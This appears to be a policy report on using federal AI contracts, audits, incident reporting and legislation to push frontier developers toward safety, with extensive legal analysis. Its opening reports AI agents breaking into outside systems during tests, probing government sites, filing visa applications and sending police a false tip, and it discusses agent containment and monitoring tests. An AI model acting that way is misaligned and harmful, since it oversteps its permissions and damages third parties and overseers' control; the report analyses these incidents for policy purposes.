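In 2026, several developers lost control of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, an independent testing group, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites.

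Anthropic then reported that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The department processed none of them, and an official said the model had not compromised the department's systems. An Anthropic model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and contacted the State Department on October 8.

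An ordinary purchasing test would not have caught any of this, because the agents escaped during the developers' own testing rather than while working for an agency. An agency might miss similar behavior even when testing an agent it planned to buy. Sayash Kapoor, who studies AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that testers used to check only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can do something harmful while booking the right flight, and testers will find it only if they examine every step.

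There appears to be no public report of a federal agency changing or suspending a contract because of these incidents, though an agency could have done so without announcing it. The government did exclude Anthropic from defense work in 2026, but over the company's limits on military use. GSA announced its new agreement with OpenAI on September 10, about two months after the attack on Hugging Face (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). The agreement's discount covers GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time. GSA says that 3.5 million federal employees had used ChatGPT under the previous deal (NDTV Profit, 2026, *OpenAI Gives US Agencies 50% Off Models, Ending $1 Per Year Deal*). Cutting off that many people would have been drastic. GSA could instead have asked for better containment of OpenAI's agents as part of the new deal, but it has not announced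 that it did.

GSA also issued new contract terms for AI on October 1 (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), but they mainly concern government data rather than developers' internal testing.

On October 9, the White House responded to Anthropic's disclosure. The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump had created five days earlier, declared that AI companies must immediately report such incidents and repair the damage. The officials called this "not optional" but named no penalty. They referred to a memorandum of understanding with the companies, presumably the accord, but none of the accord's four commitments requires companies to report incidents to the government.

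A contract clause could require developers to report serious incidents and penalize those that don't. OMB's short-lived 2024 requirement to report such incidents probably wouldn't have covered these cases, because the agencies hadn't bought the test models involved. A new clause could cover everything the developer runs, including unreleased models.

An agency could turn existing voluntary practices into contract duties, as the Defense Department did with NIST's list of security controls. In October, CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued ten such practices for responding to incidents during training and evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. They include watching for unexpected activity, confirming that an agent has been contained before letting it resume work, and notifying the government.

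### A model condition

A short clause that combined government testing with an outside audit might read as follows.

1. **Trigger.** This clause applies whenever an agency uses a frontier model, at any price and through any supplier, if the developer spends more than $100 million a year on computation for training such models.
2. **Evidence.** Before using a new model widely inside the company or releasing it, the developer must give the assessor its safety test results, secure access to the model without safeguards, its security records and complete logs of its agents' activity. It must report any unauthorized access to an outside system within 72 hours of discovering it.
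3. **Assessor.** CAISI will assign an accredited auditor, whom the developer will pay at a fixed rate. The auditor will compare the developer's practices with a published standard, and CAISI will decide whether the developer has met it.
4. **Consequence.** A developer that fails has 60 days to correct the problem. After that, agencies may place no new orders for its models until it passes, and must end existing orders within 180 days. The developer acknowledges that the accuracy of its reports is material to payment.
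5. **Appeal.** The developer may appeal within 15 days to a panel that took no part in the decision and can see any classified evidence. The panel must decide within 30 days and publish its reasons, leaving out classified details.

The trigger does not depend on price, because agencies paid a dollar or less for some of the most widely used models. Its spending threshold comes from Brad Carson's proposal. "Through any supplier" means cloud companies and integrators would have to pass the clause on to the developer. There is no fixed waiting period before a release, because federal contracts are too small to compensate developers for a long one.

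A developer could still satisfy much of this on paper. It might avoid the review by releasing a series of small updates without calling any of them a new model. CAISI could respond by ordering a review whenever a model's scores on certain tests rose by a set amount.

No published standard exists yet. If the companies wrote it, they might require only a procedure for deciding whether to delay a dangerous release, which a developer could satisfy with a document and a monthly meeting. A tougher standard would require the developer to name the releases it had delayed or changed and to explain each time it had overruled its safety staff.

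Agencies might also weaken the consequence of failing by asking for exemptions. An agency that had built its work around a model would want one if the model's developer failed, and if two or three leading developers failed in the same year, nearly every agency would want one. If CAISI granted those requests, developers would notice, and the chance of losing a contract, *q*, would fall toward zero.

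Incident reporting would be the easiest requirement to evade. The 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that barely monitors its agents would have little to report and could look safer than one that monitors them closely and reports honestly. The clause therefore penalizes late and false reports, not the incidents themselves. To check whether a developer is monitoring its agents, the auditor could run an unannounced test in which an agent tries to leave its permitted environment, and time how long the monitoring staff take to notice.

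## What the law allows the government to require of contractors

Agencies can legally require that the AI they buy be safe for their own use. Their legal position is weaker when they use a contract to control how a developer tests, secures or releases models for everyone else. No court appears to have ruled on a frontier safety condition. The best evidence on the fourth premise, that the law allows such conditions, therefore comes from cases about wages, vaccines, labor violations and diversity programs. Judges in those cases disagreed about how much a president can do without Congress.

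### The link to economy and efficiency

The president's main power over contract terms comes from the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, often called the Procurement Act. The act established GSA as the government's central buyer (Fiorentino and Hatch, *Overview of the General Services Administration*, 2023). The act's stated purpose is to give the government "an economical and efficient system" for buying goods and services, and the president may set the policies he considers necessary to carry out the act. Congress did not list those policies, so courts ask whether a condition is linked closely enough to economy and efficiency.

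Over time, presidents have used this power more often and for more purposes. *Improving Economy and Efficiency in Federal Contracting* (2022) counts 35 executive orders that relied on it between 1993 and March 2022, and finds that Congress rarely intervened for or against them.

The leading case is *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979). President Carter had asked companies to follow voluntary limits on wage and price increases, and he denied contracts worth more than $5 million to any company that would not certify compliance. Labor unions sued, but the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the condition because companies that held down their prices would tend to charge the government less. The court accepted that slower inflation could save the government money over time, even if the government sometimes had to reject the lowest bidder. It required a "sufficiently close nexus" between the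 condition and likely savings, and warned that it was not giving the president a "blank check".

*Kahn* is the most helpful precedent for a developer condition. Carter's limits covered a company's wages and prices in general, including what it charged private customers. He also used contracts to reward companies for following a voluntary standard, much as proponents want to do for AI safety.

The same court later accepted a much looser link to efficiency. In *UAW-Labor Employment and Training Corporation v. Chao* (2003), it upheld an order requiring contractors to post notices telling workers about their right not to join a union, though it conceded that the link might seem attenuated. But a president can't use the Procurement Act to override another statute. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the court struck down President Clinton's order against hiring contractors that permanently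 replaced striking workers, because federal labor law allowed companies to replace them.

### Vaccines and wages

In September 2021, President Biden ordered agencies to require COVID-19 vaccination for contractors' employees. The requirement covered people working on federal contracts and many others who shared a workplace with them. OMB reasoned that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days, so contractors would finish more work on time and at lower cost.

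Appeals courts for the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits ruled against President Biden's COVID-19 vaccine mandate for federal contractors. The Fifth Circuit worried that the same reasoning would let a president order contractors' employees to lose weight, since obesity also causes absences. The Eleventh Circuit thought procurement law let agencies specify the qualities of what they bought, but not impose a public health rule on the seller's workforce. The Ninth Circuit upheld the mandate in April 2023. Biden ended it the next month, the Ninth Circuit later vacated its ruling because the dispute was over, and the Supreme Court never settled the question.

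The courts split again over Biden's $15 minimum wage for workers on federal contracts. This time the Ninth Circuit ruled against the president, while the Fifth and Tenth Circuits ruled for him. The Fifth and Ninth Circuits have thus each ruled for the president in one dispute and against him in the other, which makes it hard to predict how either would treat an AI order. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are headquartered in the Ninth Circuit, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, is in the Fifth. A developer might also be able to sue in Washington, D.C., where *Kahn* is still binding.

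### From the agency's copy to everyone's model

A product condition easily meets the efficiency test. Even the judges who rejected the vaccine mandate would let an agency pay for a model that doesn't leak taxpayers' records, because after a leak the agency has to investigate, notify the victims and perhaps replace the system.

Developer conditions are harder to defend, but some protect the government's own purchase. The table gives the government's best argument for each of five possible conditions and the likely reply.

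| Condition | Link to the government's costs | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's copy must not leak its data | A leak would disrupt the agency's work and cost money to repair | Little, unless the rule is stricter than necessary |
| The developer must protect its main model from theft | A thief could study the model for weaknesses and use them against the agency | The agency could ask for a separately secured copy |
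| The developer must report its agents' break-ins | The agents may attack government systems, and the agency may want to stop using the model | The duty also covers break-ins that don't affect the government |
| The developer must test every new model for weapons knowledge | An attack would cost the government a great deal | Almost any public harm costs the government money |
| The developer must wait 30 days before releasing a model to anyone | Reviewers could find dangers before the public gets the model | The government is regulating sales to other people |

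The efficiency argument for the fourth condition begins to resemble the one for vaccines. Under *Kahn*, a government lawyer could say that preventing one engineered epidemic would save more than Carter's price limits could. But Carter could point to lower prices on the government's own purchases, whereas the savings from weapons testing depend on a rare event that may have nothing to do with any federal contract.

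The government could strengthen its case by showing how poor testing has interrupted service to agencies or raised their costs. For example, the Commerce Department's export restrictions of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models for all customers. An agency that depended on a model could reasonably ask for evidence that it would not suddenly become unavailable. The same reasoning does not justify a long delay before public release, which would be the hardest condition to defend.

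An order from the president would also apply more widely than a clause GSA adopted by itself. Under *40 U.S.C. § 501*, the defense secretary may exempt his department from GSA's purchasing actions when he thinks that best, unless the president directs otherwise.

### No stricter than the agency needs

An agency must also follow the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, which allows restrictive conditions in a solicitation only as far as they are necessary to meet the agency's needs or authorized by another law. A developer that objects can file a protest with GAO before offers are due. The agency then has to explain why it needs the condition, and GAO checks whether the explanation stands up to logical scrutiny.

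A laboratory buying a model to help design virus experiments could easily justify requiring tests for dangerous biology. The Department of Veterans Affairs would have a much harder time justifying the same tests for a model that summarizes disability claims. GAO gives agencies more freedom where national defense or human safety is at stake, but this usually means the safety of people who use or depend on the purchase. To justify the tests on safety grounds, the department would have to ask GAO to also consider people who might be harmed by an unrelated user of the same model.

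Giving bidders extra credit for a preferred feature is easier to defend than requiring it, because a developer that lacks the feature can still compete. The agency has to announce the scoring factor and connect it to the purchase. It could give extra credit for strong protection against theft, but it would struggle to justify basing half the score for an office chatbot on weapons testing.

The Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 is another obstacle. It directs agencies to prefer commercial products and, as far as practicable, to limit the clauses in contracts for them to those that a law or executive order requires or that match customary commercial practice. A safety clause is therefore much easier to justify if an executive order requires it than if a contracting officer adds it on their own initiative. If large banks and hospitals began asking developers for independent safety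 audits, agencies could also defend an audit clause as customary commercial practice.

Sellers have enforced the commercial preference in court. In 2016 Palantir persuaded a court that the Army had not properly considered whether a commercial product could meet its needs before seeking to have a new intelligence system built, and an appeals court agreed in 2018. A developer could similarly argue that an agency had ignored a suitable commercial model if the agency wrote a requirement that no such model met.

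### Exclusion can't make an example of anyone

Agencies may exclude a contractor to protect the government, but not to punish the contractor, which limits how they can use exclusion as an incentive. If officials expect to catch only one cheat in five, they can't lawfully make up for it by debarring each one they catch for much longer. Debarment has to reflect whether the company can be trusted now, and it normally lasts no more than three years.

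Suppose a developer hid an alarming test result in 2025, then dismissed those at fault and opened its records to an outside auditor. It could argue in 2026 that it was a responsible contractor again, however serious the original offense. Triple damages under the False Claims Act are better suited to deterrence, but they require a false claim, and careless testing doesn't involve one unless the developer has promised to test more carefully.

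Agencies also can't avoid the formal process by quietly refusing to deal with a company. In *Old Dominion Dairy Products v. Secretary of Defense* (1980), Air Force contracting officers rejected a dairy supplier for lack of integrity without telling it why or letting it respond. The appeals court in Washington held that the company was entitled to notice and a chance to respond. An agency that rejected a frontier developer because it thought the company's safety staff were lying would have to give it the same chance. The supply chain laws that the Defense Department used against Anthropic set out separate grounds and procedures for exclusion.

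### Paying for silence, or for speech

The First Amendment limits what the government can demand in return for money, even when Congress has approved the demand. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court considered a law that funded groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad. The law barred the groups from spending the money on promoting prostitution and required them to adopt a policy explicitly opposing it. Some groups feared that the policy would offend governments and make it harder to work with prostitutes, who were among those most at risk.

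The Court struck down the policy requirement by six votes to two. The majority reasoned that the government may choose which activities it pays for but may not use the money to control what a recipient says outside the program. A group that adopted the policy to receive federal money could not then express a different view in work it funded itself.

That case concerned grants, but contractors have free speech rights too. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a trash hauler said a Kansas county had ended his contract because he criticized its officials. The Court held that the First Amendment protected him from retaliation, though a judge would have to weigh his rights against the county's interests as a customer.

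Most of a frontier safety standard would cover conduct rather than speech. A company can run tests, guard model weights and monitor agents without expressing an opinion. But a condition that made a developer publicly endorse a theory of AI risk or support a safety bill would very likely be unconstitutional.

Publication requirements are harder to judge. Courts have usually let the government require businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what they sell, and a statement that a model failed two of eight tests should qualify. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because it thought the reports would force the companies to take positions on disputed subjects. A developer could make a similar objection to publishing its estimate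 of the chance that a model causes a catastrophe. An agency would take less legal risk by asking for the estimate in confidence.

A ban on publishing model weights would also raise a free speech question. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Courts have not settled whether the same protection covers the billions of numbers that make up a trained model's weights, but a developer committed to open models would probably argue that it does.

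### The Fair Pay and Safe Workplaces order

The closest precedent for rewarding a company's general good behavior with contracts is the Fair Pay and Safe Workplaces order, which President Obama signed on July 31, 2014. It failed both in court and in Congress. GAO had found in 2010 that companies with some of the largest penalties for workplace violations went on to receive federal contracts. Obama linked the order to economy and efficiency by arguing that companies that broke labor law were also more likely to perform badly.

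Companies bidding on contracts worth more than $500,000 would have to disclose violations of 14 federal labor laws and orders, and similar state laws, from the previous three years. A contracting officer, with help from a new labor compliance adviser, would then decide whether the record was good enough for the company to count as responsible. Winners would have to update their disclosures every six months, and many subcontractors would have to disclose their violations too. The order also made contractors give workers clearer pay records and restricted private arbitration of some discrimination and sexual assault claims.

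The administration took two years to write the rules and published them in August 2016. A construction industry group and its allies sued in Texas. On October 24, the day before the rules were due to take effect, Judge Marcia Crone blocked nearly all of them nationwide, leaving only the requirement for clearer pay records.

Crone found that the president had probably exceeded his authority. Congress had already decided how the government should enforce each labor law, and had made exclusion from contracts a penalty under only some of them. The rules would have let contracting officers impose that penalty under the others as well. She also objected to making companies report accusations they were still contesting. In her view, requiring companies to publish these accusations was compelled speech, and denying a company a contract because of them could violate due process.

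Congress then ended the program through the Congressional Review Act, which lets it cancel recent regulations by a simple majority. The Senate voted 49 to 48, and President Trump signed the resolution on March 27, 2017. Under the act, agencies may not reissue a canceled rule in substantially the same form unless a new law authorizes it. A frontier safety rule completed late in a president's term could also be canceled this way, and a later president who supported it might then be unable to reissue it.

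An AI safety condition would avoid part of Crone's objection because no general federal statute yet penalizes careless frontier development. If Congress passed one, developers could argue that an agency was adding a punishment Congress had not chosen. Congress could avoid this problem by stating in the same law that agencies may consider violations when awarding contracts. The government could address Crone's other main concern by waiting until a developer's appeal is over before acting on a finding against it.

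### Certifying diversity programs

The Trump administration is now defending a condition that also covers a company's behavior outside its contracts. In January 2025 the president ordered agencies to make contractors and grant recipients certify that they ran no diversity, equity and inclusion programs that violated federal antidiscrimination law. The contractors and recipients also had to agree that their compliance with that law was material to payment.

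A federal judge in Maryland blocked the certification in February 2025, but the Fourth Circuit soon let the government enforce it during the appeal. In February 2026 the appeals court threw out the injunction, reasoning that the certification as written required only compliance with existing law, and that nobody has a constitutional right to break the law. The government might still apply the requirement unlawfully in a particular case.

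A judge in Chicago reached a different result in a case brought by Chicago Women in Trades, a nonprofit that prepares women for construction jobs and receives Labor Department grants. In April 2025 he found that the certification probably violated the First Amendment. The certification covered all the group's programs, including those the group paid for itself, and did not explain which kinds of diversity work the administration considered illegal. He relied on the 2013 Supreme Court decision about HIV funding.

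The more specific order and clause of March 2026 followed these disputes. Tillipman observes that contractors have fought over what the government may require but rarely give up government contracts. GSA also gave the diversity clause priority over its AI clause. GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* (2026) reports that GSA's May advance notice of changes to its schedule contracts listed the diversity clause but not the AI clause.

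These cases suggest how to word a condition for developers. A certification that a company "does not develop AI irresponsibly" would be vague, and might lead the company to drop lawful research to be safe. A certification that it obeys a named safety statute would be much easier to defend under the Fourth Circuit's reasoning, but no such federal statute exists.

### What Congress could settle

Congress could authorize a frontier safety condition directly. That would end the argument over the Procurement Act and satisfy competition law's exception for restrictions that another law authorizes, but the First Amendment would still apply. Congress would need to say expressly that the condition covers commercial products, because new contracting laws often don't apply to them unless Congress says so or attaches civil or criminal penalties, or the FAR Council finds that an exemption would harm the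 government's interests.

Congress has already ordered some AI security requirements for defense contractors. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, told the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires and apply it to contractors through its purchasing rules. The framework covers theft, tampering and insider threats, and its protections extend to model weights. A developer that secured its main model's weights to comply would protect the public as well as the department. The same act restricted the use of AI from DeepSeek and other Chinese companies, created a team to assess AI models and set up a committee to study more advanced AI.

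Section 1513 lets the department decide how strict the requirements will be. The requirements may build on existing programs such as CMMC, whose outside assessments the department suspended in July 2026. The section doesn't require a developer to test for biological weapons knowledge or to hold back a dangerous model. Congress chose the condition on developers that is easiest to justify as protection for the government as a buyer.

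### The defense bill for fiscal 2027

The House passed its version of the next defense authorization act on July 22, 2026, by a vote of 219 to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* says the bill would create a program for reporting and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities that arise when the department develops, tests, buys or uses AI. The program could give the department better evidence about which suppliers are careless, although using that evidence in awards would be a separate decision. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports that the version the committee approved in June also included a framework to speed up the approval and deployment of AI models.

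Other parts of the House bill would make new safety clauses harder to add. Field (2026) notes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that Section 803 would limit the use of some contract clauses for commercial products, and that Section 877 would speed up the commercial purchasing reforms from the previous year's act. Frontier models are commercial products, so an agency might have a stronger safety mandate but fewer clauses for carrying it out.

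Lawmakers will sometimes consider conditions on how contractors run their businesses. For example, Section 815 of the Senate committee's bill could restrict stock buybacks by defense companies. More than three dozen industry associations asked Congress in November to leave the section out of the final bill, according to Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction*. AI developers would probably organize just as quickly against a strict safety condition.

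Congress had not finished the bill by December 1. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan effort to add AI chip export restrictions to the final text, but no similar campaign to tie defense contracts to frontier testing.

### Bills on purchasing and frontier safety

The Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act, introduced in the Senate in 2023 and the House in 2024, was the clearest earlier attempt to connect purchasing with risk management. It would have required agencies to follow NIST's voluntary AI risk framework and to incorporate it into their purchases from vendors. In 2024 a Senate committee also approved the PREPARED for AI Act, which would have required agencies to assess an AI system's risks before buying it and to put related terms into contracts. Both bills expired with that Congress. Like OMB's memoranda, they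 mainly concerned the government's own use of AI.

In the current Congress, Representative Ted Lieu's American Leadership in AI Act comes closest to a general purchasing mandate. It would require agencies to enforce technical standards for all the AI they buy, with OMB overseeing compliance, according to American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*. It would also direct CAISI to define measures of AI safety and standardize adversarial testing. If OMB included those measures in the purchasing standards, agencies would have a lawful and public basis for asking about dangerous capabilities. The bill went to seven House committees, which usually means slow progress.

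Two narrower bills would change which models the government can buy or use. The Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act would set requirements for buying foundation models and cloud services. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists it as introduced but not passed. S. 5057, a Senate bill of July 21, would prohibit the use of certain AI models across the federal government. Its full title, the *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act of 2026* (AIP, 2026), suggests that it targets fabricated sexual or other exploitative material rather than weapons or loss of control.

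The bills most concerned with frontier safety would regulate developers directly. The *FRONTIER Act*, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, would require large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they were following it. The requirement would apply to companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development and taken in more than $50 million over three years. Licensed outside organizations would also assess whether the very largest developers' precautions were adequate, which would provide the standard that current audits lack.

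Under the bill's flexible standard, a developer's precautions would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, defined partly as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in one incident. A company could therefore defend a risky model by predicting enormous benefits. Even so, a contract clause could refer to a completed assessment under the bill, so a contracting officer would not have to judge the science.

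Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a much stricter Senate bill. The bill would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing program before deploying a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with a penalty of $1 million a day for noncompliance. A year of penalties would cost a developer $365 million, more than three times the $100 million in annual federal profit assumed earlier. Direct regulation can therefore create a much stronger incentive than a contract, and it covers developers that don't want federal business.

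None of these frontier bills is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven bills carrying most of Obernolte's wider AI package had cleared committee by September 17, but none had reached the House floor. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the package's original draft would have permanently established CAISI in law and authorized $100 million a year for it, ten times its current budget. The FRONTIER Act went to a different committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Lau and colleagues report that by the end of that month its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it and might go ahead without him.

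Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, on November 19. The act, which is unrelated to the Senate bill with the same short name, would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties and give the government emergency power to stop a dangerous model. The legislative text is still to come, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

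Bills that don't pass by early January 2027 will expire, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers but be well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. A purchasing mandate would therefore need President Trump's support, unless it were part of a bill he was unwilling to veto, such as the annual defense bill.

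## Ideological neutrality and other aims in civilian AI contracts

The fifth premise is that the people who set contract terms want safety. Since July 2025, officials have added detailed conditions on language models to civilian contracts, but mostly for other reasons. The White House wanted politically neutral answers. GSA wanted American suppliers, control over government data and, in an early draft, the right to use a model for any lawful purpose. Only a few of the resulting terms mention safety, although an official who cared about it could make good use of them.

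### The order against "woke AI"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on July 23, 2025. The order requires agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

Truth-seeking means a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality means it should be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A model can therefore write a campaign speech on request, and developers can apparently give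 it contestable values as long as they publish them.

Trump's main argument for the order was about accuracy. Its best-known example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them. The model was apparently Gemini, which Google stopped from generating pictures of people in February 2024 because of such errors. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) points out that the order counts "diversity, equity, and inclusion" among the social agendas that agencies should keep out of their AI.

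Trump also argued that the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Supporters of safety conditions in contracts reason similarly, since they too want the government to refuse to buy some models that it has not banned.

There is a good case for some condition of this kind, because a veteran who asks a government chatbot about a benefit shouldn't get an answer influenced by the developer's politics, whatever those are. Critics mostly object to letting an administration decide what counts as ideology, especially when its order's leading example is a cause associated with its opponents.

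### What OMB told agencies to request

OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued the guidance on December 11, 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04; Vought, 2025) requires agencies to write the principles into every new solicitation or order for a language model. Agencies should also change existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before using an option to extend them. They had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report model answers that violated the principles.

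The memorandum covers any language model an agency buys, however the agency plans to use it, but it exempts national security systems, models under free open-source licenses, and AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administration.

For every purchase, the agency must request four things from the vendor:

- the acceptable use policy, in which the developer explains what customers may and may not do with the model
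- a model, system or data card
- tutorials or other guidance for users
- a way for users to complain about answers that violate the principles

An agency can request more if it needs to, for example because the public will use the model. The memorandum suggests asking about the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything), the kinds of answers that filters block, red-teaming for bias and the results of bias tests. It also suggests asking whether any training took place abroad, and whether the vendor changed the model to comply with rules from any government other than the federal one. Those could include safety rules from California or the European Union. OMB attached no penalty to such changes, but a developer that had strengthened its safeguards to comply with a state law would have to explain them if asked, while a competitor that had ignored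 the law would not.

Vought advised agencies to avoid, "where practicable", making vendors hand over sensitive technical data such as model weights, which leaves agencies some room to demand weights in unusual cases. The advice also makes sense for safety, because every extra copy of a frontier model's weights gives thieves another target.

Agencies should also describe the requirements in their contracts as "material to eligibility and payment". This wording is meant to support termination for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. A termination for default, unlike one for convenience, means the contractor was at fault, and other agencies may hold it against the company later. Calling the terms material can also help the government bring a False Claims Act case.

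Crowell & Moring, a law firm that advises contractors, described the guidance as relatively limited but also as the federal government's most significant regulation of AI so far. It is limited because it doesn't prohibit any particular model and mostly requires companies to provide information. The firm thought it significant because the government buys so much that its rules can affect how companies develop products. That may be true in general, but less so for frontier developers, which earn little from federal contracts.

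OMB's memorandum M-26-04 restored some of the disclosure, including model cards, that OMB had dropped from its purchasing rules in M-25-22 eight months earlier. The cards usually summarize a model's training, its known risks and what the developer has done about them. A footnote allows agencies to use these disclosures "more broadly in the evaluation of offers" if the solicitation includes suitable scoring factors. A contracting officer could therefore announce extra credit for thorough testing and use the cards to award it. OMB didn't tell anyone to do this, and the memorandum expires on December 11, 2027 unless OMB extends it.

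### The Energy Department's clause

OMB left agencies to write their own contract language. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May 8 letter to contracting officers, provided a complete clause that officers had to start using immediately. The letter applies when an AI system or language model is a main part of what the department is buying.

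The clause binds subcontractors at every tier, so it could cover a developer that is two or three contracts away from the government. But a developer that sells access on standard terms could argue that it is an ordinary supplier rather than a subcontractor. Vought had already conceded that what an agency can learn through a reseller depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate.

The Energy Department's neutrality clause is stricter than OMB's principle, which prohibits developers from intentionally building in ideological judgments. The clause prohibits a system's default answers from systematically favoring or disfavoring "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint", even if the developer didn't intend them to. The contractor must test for bias, correct any serious bias at its own expense and check every year that the system still complies.

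When a contractor breaks a condition, the department first sends a written notice and gives the contractor time to fix the problem. If the contractor doesn't fix it, the department can withhold payment, stop using particular functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance ratings or end the contract. An official who would never cut off thousands of users might well refuse to pay an invoice, so *q*, the chance that the seller is penalized for breaking a condition, should be higher than if termination were the only option.

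Parts of the clause could serve safety directly. At the department's request, the contractor must describe its red-teaming before deployment, and the clause does not restrict this to tests for bias. The contractor must also give advance notice of changes to its safety policies that are likely to affect the safety of the model's answers. Under the letter, officers are to include scoring criteria on "responsible AI and risk mitigation capability" in solicitations, which could help a careful developer win contracts.

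But the letter does not yet cover the contracts under which companies and universities run most of the department's national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons. The department said applying the policy to research was too complicated and promised more guidance. The letter therefore leaves out much of the work in which a model's knowledge of nuclear physics or biology would matter most.

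### GSA's March draft

GSA's clause reaches further because many agencies buy through its contracts. GSA circulated an early version in January 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026), and a second draft on March 6. By then, Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and GSA had ended its OneGov agreement with the company, as ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms* (2026) reports.

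The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government a license to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred the system from refusing a request because of the seller's "discretionary policies". ExecutiveGov explains that GSA wanted agencies to keep their flexibility after buying a system. The Defense Department was demanding a similar term from its suppliers.

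The draft's license terms could have weakened safeguards against dangerous uses. The draft would not have required a developer to retrain a model or alter its weights, so the model could have kept any refusals it learned in training. A separate filter that blocked lawful work on dangerous viruses would apparently have had to be removed. Removing it might be appropriate for a biodefense laboratory, but the same license would have applied to an office with 10,000 ordinary users, where a criminal might steal any user's account. The draft let an agency and a seller agree on different license terms for a particular order, so a cautious agency could have kept the filter.

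GSA also went further than OMB on foreign AI. OMB had told agencies to prefer American systems, but GSA's draft prohibited any AI component "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". Read literally, this could have disqualified an American model because of one piece of open-source AI software from Canada or France.

On neutrality, GSA copied the order's two principles and gave "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as its example of an ideological dogma. Contractors had to make "commercial efforts" to comply. If an agency ended a contract because the contractor violated the principles, the contractor would owe the reasonable cost of removing the system.

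A less noticed provision would have required contractors to carry out, on request and as far as possible, any OMB directive on AI issued during the contract. A later OMB memorandum on dangerous capabilities could have applied to existing contracts without renegotiation, but a later president could also have used the provision to remove safeguards.

### Two rounds of objections

GSA planned to add the terms to its schedule contracts in the spring, but postponed them after complaints from industry and gave companies until April 3 to comment. It published a revised draft in the Federal Register on June 17. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) invited more comments and left open whether the agency would use formal rulemaking or a class deviation.

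GSA gave up some of its most controversial terms in June. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, GSA backed away from the license for any lawful purpose and replaced the ban on foreign components with a preference for American models. The revised draft covered only language models that processed government data, rather than AI in general. Contractors would get written notice of a violation and a chance to correct it before GSA ended a contract.

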